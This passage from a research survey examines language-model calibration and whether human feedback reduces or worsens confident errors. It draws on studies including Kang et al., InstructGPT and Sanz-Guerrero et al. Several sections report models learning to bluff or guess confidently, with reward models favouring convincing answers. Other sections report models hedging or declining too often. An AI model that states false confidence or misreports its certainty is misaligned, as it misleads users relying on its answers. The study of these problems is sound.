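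More encouragingly for new tasks, the model's confidence rose when the prompt included a relevant article, although the training had not included any such articles. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model put its chance of answering correctly at 18%. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, the figure rose to 78%. The model's confidence estimates were less reliable with hints for math problems, because hints that led to a wrong answer also raised them, though less than good hints did.

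### Calibration about the meaning of an answer

The correct answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, a problem that multiple-choice questions avoid. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) measured confidence on open questions by sampling 50 answers to each one and grouping those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", whether as one word or a full sentence, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

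More than 650 evaluations tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia, difficult factual questions, school math and competition-style math. Nearly all the base models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. The more accurate models were no better calibrated than the less accurate ones.

The explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that training removes any miscalibration that a simple adjustment could fix. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The average loss from the choice of answer is −0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3, or 0.696. Lowering the probability of every wording of the top answer so that the total is 60%, and raising everything else in proportion, would reduce the loss to 0.673.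 This kind of calibration directly compares confidence with accuracy, unlike δ in the previous section.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They did not prove that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments, but treat this as a plausible assumption with partial theoretical support.

An adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to reach each answer. It does not need to identify the right answer. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons for five base models to predict the distribution of each model's own answers to school math problems. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the model tended to be well calibrated.

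Step-by-step reasoning breaks the condition, because the model can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. Base models that reasoned through math problems before answering were underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts at a problem give the same answer, the model's confidence in that answer is 60%, but on school math problems the most common answer was almost always right. Reinforcement learning and DPO can also break calibration, since they train the model on something other than prediction loss.

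The argument covers only data that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that each kind of question makes up a reasonable share of that text, and they expect base models to be miscalibrated on open-ended TruthfulQA questions because these concern common misconceptions. The good TruthfulQA result in 2022 does not contradict this, because those models chose from listed options. The argument also excludes tasks that barely occur in the pretraining text. The experiments do not show whether confidence holds up on such tasks, because every prompt contained five worked examples in the required style.

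### How the examples in a prompt tilt the answer

Worked examples improve calibration on average, but they can also introduce errors. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied GPT-2 and GPT-3 on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Changing only the order of four examples in the prompt could move the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54%, close to chance, to 93%.

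They traced this instability to three biases. GPT-3 favored labels that were frequent in the examples. It also favored labels near the end of the prompt, and this bias could outweigh the first. After three positive examples followed by one negative one, it called nearly 90% of reviews negative, although half were positive. Finally, it favored words common in pretraining text. When it sorted texts into 14 equally frequent categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

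The researchers measured this tilt by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", after the same examples. An unbiased model would rate it 50% positive and 50% negative. They then divided the model's probabilities for each real input by its probabilities for the blank one. Suppose the blank input gets 0.7 positive and 0.3 negative, and a real review gets 0.6 and 0.4:

| | Positive | Negative |
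|---|---|---|
| Blank input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Real review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Real review ÷ blank input | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled to add up to one | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The correction changes the model's answer from positive to negative, because the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 for this review and a higher probability when it is shown no review at all.

This correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and it needs no labeled data, so it suits a new task. But it assumes that the labels are equally likely before the model has read the input. If nine out of ten reviews were positive, the correction would remove a justified preference for the positive label.

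Zhao and colleagues use "calibrate" to mean correcting an offset, as in zeroing a scale, and distinguish this from matching confidence to accuracy. The corrected 0.61 is a better basis for choosing a label, but the method doesn't ensure that such answers are right 61% of the time. Their experiments do show why raw probabilities can mislead on a new task. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a high probability of being positive, but raising the cutoff from 50% to 68% would have brought its accuracy to 94%. As with P(IK) on arithmetic, the probabilities ranked the examples well, but their values were off.

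### Probability split between wordings

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes another way a model's probabilities can misrepresent its preferences. In one example, the question is what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can get a higher probability. Similarly, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when the researchers wrote the right answer as "U.S. of A."

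Their remedy scores each option by how much the question raises its probability:

score = P(answer after the question) ÷ P(answer after a neutral lead-in)

Suppose the question raises the probability of "whirlpool bath" from 0.0001 to 0.01 and that of "puddle" from 0.005 to 0.02. Dividing each new probability by the old one gives "whirlpool bath" a score of 100 and "puddle" a score of only 4, even though "puddle" has the higher probability. This division works much like the blank-input correction, and it also offsets the preference for common words.

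The new score improved accuracy on most of the question sets. Compared with the better of two standard scoring methods, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.8% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. It lowered accuracy on some others, including a drop from 77.2% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage.

In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) worked out when splitting probability among synonyms can change which answer a model picks. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Only 0.10 remains for everything else, so even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined probability would be 0.45, still below that of "whirlpool bath". In most cases, listing the options in the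 prompt and adding a single example concentrated enough probability on the options to rule out any effect of wording.

Listing the options did not always raise accuracy, and it made accuracy substantially worse for some models with no training beyond text prediction, including OPT 30B and a mid-sized GPT-3. These models put more probability on the permitted answers but chose among them less accurately. Split wording distorts how researchers read a model's confidence, and they can largely avoid it, but doing so doesn't stop the model from choosing the wrong answer.

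### Stated confidence under a change of task

The results so far concern probabilities that most users never see. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to write its confidence as a percentage after each answer. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems of varying difficulty. Each problem came with GPT-3's own answer, and the target percentage was GPT-3's accuracy on problems of that type.

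They then tested the model on two other sets of problems. "Multiply-divide" covered operations such as multiplication and remainders. "Multi-answer" asked questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 100. The table compares the model's stated percentages with two confidence figures taken from token probabilities and with a single percentage applied to every answer. Calibration error here is similar to ECE, but each bin holds the same number of answers.

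| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Fixed percentage | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

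Lin and colleagues concluded that stated confidence generalized reasonably well to both sets. The Multi-answer figures support this, although the model's Brier score of 0.220 was not much better than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. The Multiply-divide figures don't support it, because the fixed percentage had about the same Brier score as the model's stated confidence and less than half the calibration error. Both sets also still consisted of short arithmetic questions, so the change of task was modest.

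On the Multi-answer set, all the confidence signals were too low. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training set's problem types and 65% on the Multi-answer set's, but its confidence did not rise enough to match. A model that keeps its usual level of confidence on a new task will be underconfident if the task is easier and, more dangerously, overconfident if it is harder.

The researchers also tried putting examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. With 50 examples, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning. Because 50 examples can cover only a small part of the range of problems, the researchers suggest that GPT-3 already had internal features related to the correctness of its answers and learned from the examples how to use them.

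### Whether internal signals of truth transfer

If a model has such features, a detector that reads them directly might work on any task. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested this with probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. They used four models from the Mistral and Llama families and ten datasets covering factual questions, math, common-sense reasoning and the sentiment of film reviews.

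Probes worked best when they read the activations at the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one Mistral chat model, such a probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on math, while the best scores from token probabilities were 0.75 and 0.71.

The researchers got these results by training and testing each probe on the same dataset. On other datasets, the probes usually still beat chance, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence of a universal internal signal of truth. But these transferred probes rarely did better than the token probabilities, which require no probe. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that call on similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

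The team also scored transfer generously. If a probe ranked wrong answers above right ones on a new dataset, they reversed its output before scoring it. Someone using the probe on a new task without labeled answers would not know to reverse it.

In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe trained for the task to pick one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question, including those where the model usually gave a wrong answer but occasionally the right one. The models' activations contained useful information that did not determine what the models wrote. But the researchers needed labeled answers from the same task to extract it, and a new task has none.

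### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Most of the early experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the sizes of the effects, especially GPT-3's biases towards certain labels, may not apply to current models. The finding about listed options has held up well. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the ECE of six recent base models on MMLU. It compared the probabilities of the option letters with two other signals, obtained by asking the model about each of the four options separately.

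| Base model | ECE: option letters | ECE: P(True) | ECE: stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.52 |

The same models are thus well calibrated by one measure and very badly calibrated by another on the same questions. Three-quarters of the options are wrong, so a model that gave every option 0% would have an ECE of only 0.25. An ECE above that must be at least partly due to overconfidence, and five of the six models exceed it when they state a percentage. Base models' stated confidence is still unreliable, as it was in GPT-3 before training.

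The P(True) column needs more caution because P(True) can be calibrated but almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 (4B), for example, has the lowest ECE in the table, but its Brier score for P(True) is 0.188, the same as that of a model that gives every option 25%. Llama 3.1 (70B) has a similar ECE but a Brier score of 0.099, so its P(True) does separate right answers from wrong ones.

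The early finding that calibration improves with size now looks weaker. On the option letters, the larger model is slightly better calibrated in the Llama and Qwen families but worse in the Gemma family, and Nakkiran and colleagues found no trend when they grouped answers by meaning. On math, they found that base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately. By contrast, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE above 0.3 on competition problems, though the models it tested may already have had some post-training.

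Few comparable figures exist for the strongest current systems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. They also point out that researchers have not agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for open-ended writing, where many answers are acceptable. Many of the new tasks people give language models involve this kind of writing.

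## The view that human feedback corrects confident errors

A pretrained model often has some information about whether its answers are right, but this information may barely affect what it writes. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use this information. The news site The Decoder reported on the talk, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg explained the main argument at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023).

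### The argument

Schulman argues that a model has some information about what it knows, but the people who write example answers can't see that information, so they sometimes include facts the model never learned. By imitating these answers, the model learns to answer whether or not it knows. Feedback on the model's own answers can undo this, because a made-up answer will usually score badly and "I don't know" can score better.

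Schulman pictured a pretrained model as a network of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a procedure for reading answers off that network. A training example might ask for the genre of *Star Wars* and give the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example only teaches it to answer questions correctly. Another example might ask for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and give the answer "Solo". If that fact was missing from the pretraining text, the example trains the model to make up answers, even though this answer is correct.

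Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, such as "What are common causes of flu". It doesn't cover creative writing, or tasks such as summarization where the prompt supplies the facts. He also considers two other reasons for preferring reinforcement learning. The first is that imitation penalizes a model for wording a good answer differently from the example, which he finds unconvincing because imitation works well in practice. The second is that a learner gains more from testing its own guesses and being told which are wrong than from seeing only correct examples. This second reason resembles the theorem by Kalavasis and colleagues that strings labeled as invalid remove the conflict between validity and breadth.

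Goldberg uses "reinforcement learning" to mean any training in which something outside the model scores its answers. He suggests that the scorer could be a second language model instead of a person, rating how closely each answer matches one written by a human. His argument is therefore about accurate feedback from any source, and it supports human feedback only to the extent that people judge answers correctly.

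Schulman said that models seem able to estimate whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions. The experiments by Kadavath and colleagues support this claim for familiar kinds of questions. On unfamiliar subjects, however, their predictor's confidence levels were often far off, even where it still ranked questions well by how likely the model was to know the answer. A model that has learned to decline to answer when its confidence is below a certain level could therefore decline far too often or too rarely on a new task.

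### How imitation could teach a model to guess

A December 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, argued against imitation before Schulman did. Behavior cloning is training a model to imitate demonstrations, as in supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the demonstrator asks a question whenever they lack information. If they know more than the model does, they ask less often than the model should, and the model copies their rate of asking. It then has to guess what it still doesn't know, and it acts on each guess as confidently as the demonstrator acted on knowledge.

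If h stands for the facts that the person knew and the model doesn't, the best imitation of the person's answers is

P(answer) = sum over h of P(answer | h) × P(h)

A model that follows this formula in effect draws a value of h at random, according to the probabilities it assigns, and then answers as though it had observed that value. Suppose contractors write 1,000 answers about people's birthdays and know the date every time, but the model has learned nothing about 300 of these people. Unless it memorizes the 300 dates, its best imitation is to write a plausible date in the usual wording. It never writes "I don't know", because none of the examples contain it. If users later ask about a similar mix of people, about 30% of the answers will be guesses, and nearly all of those will be wrong.

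A model can also know more than its demonstrators, in which case it learns to ask for information it doesn't need. The post treats this as less dangerous, though it wastes effort and can make the model look less knowledgeable than it is. In principle, trainers could keep a model from learning to guess by putting everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt. But people rely on a great deal of unstated knowledge, and if the trainers leave something out, the model gives no sign that it is guessing.

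Some readers of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning usually adjusts all of a model's parameters, so it could add the missing fact just as pretraining would. They would expect a model trained on the Han Solo example to be more likely to answer "Solo" afterward. Goldberg allows for this, but he considers memorizing a single answer harmless and of little use, because the examples are meant to teach the model to answer other questions. The dispute is about whether models mainly learn the fact or the habit.

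*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) describes a controlled experiment that isolated the effect of fine-tuning a model on new facts. The researchers classified facts by how well the model already knew them. The model struggled to learn new facts and mostly learned to use those it already knew. When it did learn new facts, it hallucinated more. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) adds that in this experiment the tendency to hallucinate grew with the proportion of new facts in the fine-tuning data.

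These results fit Schulman's account, but they may have another explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* cites a 2025 study in which learning a new fact made its answer more probable even in irrelevant contexts. A model fine-tuned on the Han Solo example might then write "Solo" in reply to questions about other films because it had overgeneralized that fact, not because it had learned a general habit of guessing. Both explanations suggest fine-tuning only on facts the model already knows, which several teams have tried. The 2024 experiment used only short questions answered from memory, and its researchers caution that such filtering still needs testing on longer texts.

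Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested more directly the habit of guessing. They proposed that a fine-tuned model falls back on the same "blind guess" for every question it knows nothing about. This guess is the distribution of answers that gives the lowest average loss over all the unfamiliar training examples. If they were right, changing only those examples should change how the model later answers unfamiliar questions.

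The experiments used Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, and began with the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The less probability the pretrained model gave to a question's correct option, the more unfamiliar the question was considered. In one version of the training data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. Both fine-tuned models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the even spread approached 25% for each letter, while the other model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

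On trivia questions, Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. They then compared three sets of training labels:

| Labels in the fine-tuning data | Behavior as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
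| The same number of "I don't know" labels, but not matched to familiarity | No change in how often it said "I don't know" |

The top row matches Schulman's prediction. Every label was true, and the model still learned to answer questions whose answers it didn't know. But the middle row counts against Goldberg's stronger claim that truthful answering *requires* reinforcement learning, since imitation alone taught the model to decline in roughly the right places. Goldberg thought imitation couldn't do this because trainers don't know what a model knows, but Kang and colleagues measured what their model knew. The bottom row shows that they needed to, as adding some "I don't know" answers to the data does not teach a model when to use them.

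The measurement is easy for trivia, which has an answer key. For a biography, someone would have to write a version that left out exactly the details this particular model lacks, which Kang and colleagues consider expensive. So the advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation seems largely practical, and it is greatest for long answers.

The labels also fit only the model the trainers made them for. In 2023 many developers were training small open models to imitate the answers of OpenAI's larger ones, as in the Alpaca project. Schulman predicted that the small models would hallucinate more, because the larger models' answers contain facts that the small models lack. Goldberg adds that a small model may learn to decline questions it could have answered, because the larger model declined them.

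### What a reward can teach

Kang and colleagues also trained Llama 2 with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT. On both the exam and the trivia questions, the model could answer or decline. The researchers compared two sets of rewards that differed only in the value of declining:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Declining | What the model learned to do on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
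| +2 | −3 | −3 | Guess |
| +2 | −3 | 0 | Decline |

A right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 3, so an answer with probability p of being right earns 5p − 3 on average. Answering is better than declining at any p above zero if declining earns −3, but only at p above 60% if declining earns 0. A blind guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, so it is better than declining in the first case but not in the second. The same algorithm therefore produced a model that bluffs or a model that declines, depending on the reward for declining.

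This confirms that feedback can teach a model to stop answering when it lacks the knowledge, but the feedback came from an answer key. Kang and colleagues also drew the test questions from the same source as the training questions, so they did not test whether the model would do the same on a new task.

Goldberg points out that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces, and a model might never write "I don't know" by itself. Ouyang and colleagues used 256,000 sampled answers in the reinforcement learning for InstructGPT. A model that declined once in 100,000 answers would have done so two or three times in the whole run, too rarely to learn much from it. Goldberg's solution is to teach the phrase by imitation first and then use rewards to teach when it is appropriate. Schulman similarly suggested using examples to show a model how to express doubt, challenge a premise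 or admit a mistake, and then using reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

Another possible obstacle is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues that reinforcement learning should improve calibration, since an overconfident or underconfident model earns less reward. But the standard penalty applies equally to changes that fix calibration and to any other changes, including those that exploit a flaw in the reward.

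For InstructGPT, at least, the penalty was small. Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02. If the model went from declining some kind of question 1% of the time to declining it 90% of the time, the penalty each time it declined would be 0.02 × ln 90, or about 0.09 points. In the reward model's formula, a gap of 0.09 points means that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer about 52% of the time. Even a slight preference for declining, or for bluffing, could therefore outweigh the penalty.

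### When the scorer doesn't know either

Checking every answer during reinforcement learning is usually too expensive, so a reward model scores the answers instead. The reward model is itself a language model with gaps in its knowledge. To test how these gaps affect its scores, Kang and colleagues trained reward models to give correct answers a score of 1 and wrong answers a score of 0. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the reward model later rated unfamiliar answers as correct, including wrong ones. When they were all wrong, it rated unfamiliar answers as wrong.

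They argue that scores that are too high do more damage than scores that are too low. If a reward model gives an invented detail a high score, reinforcement learning encourages the chatbot to invent more. If it gives a true but obscure detail a low score, the chatbot merely becomes less informative. They therefore wanted a reward model that gives low scores to unfamiliar material, so they trained it on answers sampled from the same pretrained model it was built from. That model's answers about unfamiliar material are mostly wrong, so the reward model learns to associate such material with low scores.

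Kang and colleagues compared this pessimistic reward model with one trained on answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, many of which contain facts that Llama 2 hasn't learned. The tasks were writing biographies and summarizing the plots of films and books. An automatic tool called FActScore counted the true and false claims in each answer, which earned 2 points for each true claim and lost 3 for each false one. The reward models learned to predict this score. The table gives the share of claims in the final models' answers that were true.

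| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, pessimistic reward model | 64% | 80% |

For plots, changing the reward model accounted for 26 of the 35 percentage points gained. The model trained with the pessimistic reward model stated at least as many true facts as the imitation-only model and far fewer false ones, so it did not improve by saying almost nothing. Its answers became vaguer on obscure subjects, however. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the imitation-only model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The other model described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is much closer to the truth.

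InstructGPT may have had the problem that this method avoids. Its reward model had 6 billion parameters and scored answers from a model with 175 billion. The larger model had presumably learned many facts that the smaller one could not check. In such cases, the score would depend on whether raters had tended to like or dislike unfamiliar claims. Ouyang and colleagues chose the smaller reward model because it saved computation and because training the larger one could be unstable. Another remedy is to give the reward model outside information, as Sun and colleagues did for models that handle images, but Kang and colleagues note that such information isn't always available.

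### Schulman's own reservations

Schulman did not claim that RLHF, as OpenAI practiced it in 2023, had solved the problem. According to The Decoder, he said that long answers are hard to score because they usually mix truth and error. A program might have one mistake in 100 lines, and a statement can be misleading without being false. Raters may also lack the information to check a claim, so the method rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". He saw some promise in having models retrieve and cite sources, as OpenAI's WebGPT did, and in using other AI models to help with training, because raters were finding it hard to keep up.

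He also criticized rewards based on rankings. A rater who ranks one answer above another doesn't record how much better it is. The size of the gap between the reward model's scores for two answers therefore reflects how consistently raters prefer one, not how serious the error in the other is.

An invented example shows how raters who miss errors can reward guessing. Suppose raters prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time, but prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer only 60% of the time, because they often don't notice the error. If the reward model learns these preferences exactly, a right answer scores ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or 2.94 points, above "I don't know", and a wrong answer scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40), or 0.41 points, below it. If p is the chance that a guess is right, guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when 2.94p is greater than 0.41(1 − p), which is true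 when p is above about 12%. If raters preferred "I don't know" to a wrong answer 95% of the time, the threshold would be 50%.

Human preferences can thus reward a model for declining, as the argument requires, and still leave it guessing on most of the questions it can't answer. The size of this effect depends on how often raters recognize a wrong answer.

### InstructGPT on tasks with supplied text

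The original evidence for this view comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors mark each answer "yes" or "no" for hallucination. On tasks with supplied text, InstructGPT hallucinated in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. A summary with one invented detail gets the same "yes" as a summary with ten, so these percentages measure how many answers contained a hallucination, not how many claims were false.

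InstructGPT differs from GPT-3 in having had both imitation training and reinforcement learning, so separating their effects requires a model that had only the imitation training. A reader of Goldberg's post pointed out that, according to a chart in the InstructGPT paper, this model hallucinated less than either GPT-3 or InstructGPT. Another reader replied that the chart combines models of three sizes, and that the imitation-only model has the advantage only at the largest size.

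OpenAI's figures support the first reader. Its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), stated that the InstructGPT models "make up facts less often", which is true compared with GPT-3. It gave hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the model trained only by imitation and 17.2% for InstructGPT. The last figure is lower than the paper's 21%, possibly because it covers only the largest model; the announcement's toxicity scores match those of the largest models in the paper. By either figure, InstructGPT hallucinated more than twice as often as the imitation-only model.

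The difference between 7.8% and 17.2% includes the effect of a different starting point, so it doesn't quite show that reinforcement learning made hallucination worse. Ouyang and colleagues trained the imitation-only model for 16 passes through the example answers. They started reinforcement learning from a separate model, trained for only two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Answer length could also play a part, because the contractors' example answers to their own prompts averaged just 38 tokens, and a model that imitates short answers has less room to invent things.

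These figures also provide little evidence for or against Schulman's argument. In a summarization task, the prompt gives the writer and the model the same facts, so imitation shouldn't teach the model to go beyond its knowledge. Goldberg expects imitation to work very well on such tasks, and a rate of 7.8% is consistent with that. The widely cited drop from 41% to 21% was measured on a kind of task that Schulman's argument was never meant to cover.

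### InstructGPT on questions of fact

TruthfulQA is a better test because its 817 questions are about the world and come with no text to draw on. Ouyang and colleagues used three prompts: one with six example questions and answers, one with only an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and one with both. Models trained for the purpose then judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. A refusal counts as true but uninformative.

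The table covers the models with 175 billion parameters, including a version of InstructGPT whose reinforcement learning did not include pretraining text. The researchers had included some of this text when training InstructGPT because its scores on other tests fell without it.

| Model | Examples only: true and informative | Examples only: false | Instruction only: true and informative | Instruction only: false | Both: true and informative | Both: false |
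|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25% | 72% | 23% | 43% | 24% | 56% |
| Imitation only | 27% | 49% | 26% | 34% | 21% | 15% |
| InstructGPT without pretraining text | 75% | 25% | 38% | 12% | 59% | 6% |
| InstructGPT | 69% | 29% | 49% | 19% | 32% | 39% |

When the prompt contained only examples, the results supported Schulman's view. InstructGPT gave false answers 29% of the time, compared with 49% for the imitation-only model, and gave far more answers that were both true and informative. This is the paper's strongest evidence that human feedback helped on questions the model had to answer from its own knowledge.

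The imitation-only model, however, made fewer false statements than GPT-3, mainly because 24% of its answers were true but uninformative, compared with 3% of GPT-3's. This doesn't quite fit the argument, since a model that learned from imitation to answer regardless of what it knows should have made more false statements. The model seems to have learned some caution as well as some confidence from the contractors' examples.

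When the prompt contained both the examples and the instruction permitting the model to decline, InstructGPT's share of false answers rose from 29% to 39%, while the imitation-only model's fell to 15%. Ouyang and colleagues write that with this kind of prompt, their models tend to be truthful and uninformative instead of confidently wrong. In the table, that description fits the version without pretraining text much better than it fits InstructGPT, since that version was wrong only 6% of the time. But Ouyang and colleagues were describing human ratings, which may differ from the automatic judgments in the table.

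Including the smaller models makes it easier to see which differences are consistent, because three model sizes and three prompts give nine comparisons between any two kinds of training.

| Comparison | Share of true answers higher in | Share of true and informative answers higher in |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT without pretraining text, against imitation only | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| InstructGPT, against imitation only | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

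Reinforcement learning nearly always led to more answers that were both true and informative. Whether it also led to fewer false answers depended on whether the training included pretraining text, which lowered the share of true answers in all nine comparisons between versions with and without it. This fits the view that learning to predict text is a source of falsehoods. TruthfulQA is especially likely to show the effect, because its questions invite misconceptions that are common in text. A developer who adds pretraining text to protect a model's other abilities may therefore lose some of the benefit of the feedback.

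### Hedging in the wrong places

Ouyang and colleagues also published some of InstructGPT's mistakes. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately, listing the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknown factors. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and reported what "some experts believe", but added that no hard scientific evidence supported the theories.

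The researchers suspect that the hedging arose partly because they had instructed the contractors to reward a willingness to admit uncertainty. If so, human feedback taught the model to express doubt, but the model expressed doubt about whether a pumpkin would burst when it almost certainly would. They attribute the sock answer to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. In both cases, the model failed to learn *when* to express doubt, which Schulman expected reinforcement learning to teach. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate mistakes, so the examples don't indicate how often such mistakes occurred.

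The hallucination figures may also reflect the contractors' instructions, which were to put helpfulness first in training and truthfulness first only in the final evaluation. A contractor comparing two summaries during training could reasonably have preferred a fuller summary with a small invented detail to an accurate but thin one. In the evaluation, the same detail would have counted as a hallucination. Even in the evaluation, contractors were supposed to favor a much more helpful answer over a slightly more truthful one, except in areas such as medical or legal advice.

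On this explanation, the higher rate of hallucination came from what the researchers asked people to reward, and different instructions could have lowered it. Ouyang and colleagues did not train a second model to prioritize truthfulness, so their results can't confirm this. They were exploring ways to prioritize truthfulness during training by having the model refuse some requests, but they worried it would also refuse harmless ones. Goldberg similarly worries that a model rewarded for saying "I don't know" may say it too often.

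## The view that human feedback makes models overconfident and less truthful

Chat models usually get more questions right than their base versions, but their confidence matches their accuracy less well. Researchers who think human feedback makes confident errors worse rely mainly on this comparison. In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared versions of the six open models whose base versions were well calibrated on MMLU's option letters. They tested each model in three forms: the base version, the post-trained version with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained version in the chat format, which separates the user's turns from the assistant's.

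| Model | ECE: base | ECE: post-trained, plain prompt | ECE: post-trained, chat format | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 63% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49% | 58% |
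| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73% | 74% |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 of ECE, so most of the increase in miscalibration comes from the training. The increase varies widely between models. With the plain prompt, ECE rose by about 2 points for the larger Llama model and by 32 for the smaller Gemma.

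In the chat format, the larger Gemma answered 74.5% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.245. At that accuracy, a model with 100% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 0.255, so Gemma's option probabilities contained almost no sign of doubt. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but values this high are possible only if it covers the chosen option alone.)

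Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace this pattern to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the model's calibration became poor after RLHF. They call the problem universal, but they chose their four test models because these were notably badly calibrated, and they passed over Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, also found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's token probabilities.

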